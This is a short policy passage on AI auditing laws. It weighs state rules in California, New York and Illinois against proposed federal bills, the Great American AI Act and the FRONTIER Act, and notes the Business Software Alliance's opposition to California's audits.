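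Different state rules add another burden. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws because they would set standards for one state while national and international ones were still developing. In Congress, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would put audits or similar duties into federal law. A single set of duties would spare developers from preparing separate reports for California, New York and Illinois, which would help small companies most. But a badly chosen threshold would then fail across the whole country, with no stricter state rules to catch what it missed.
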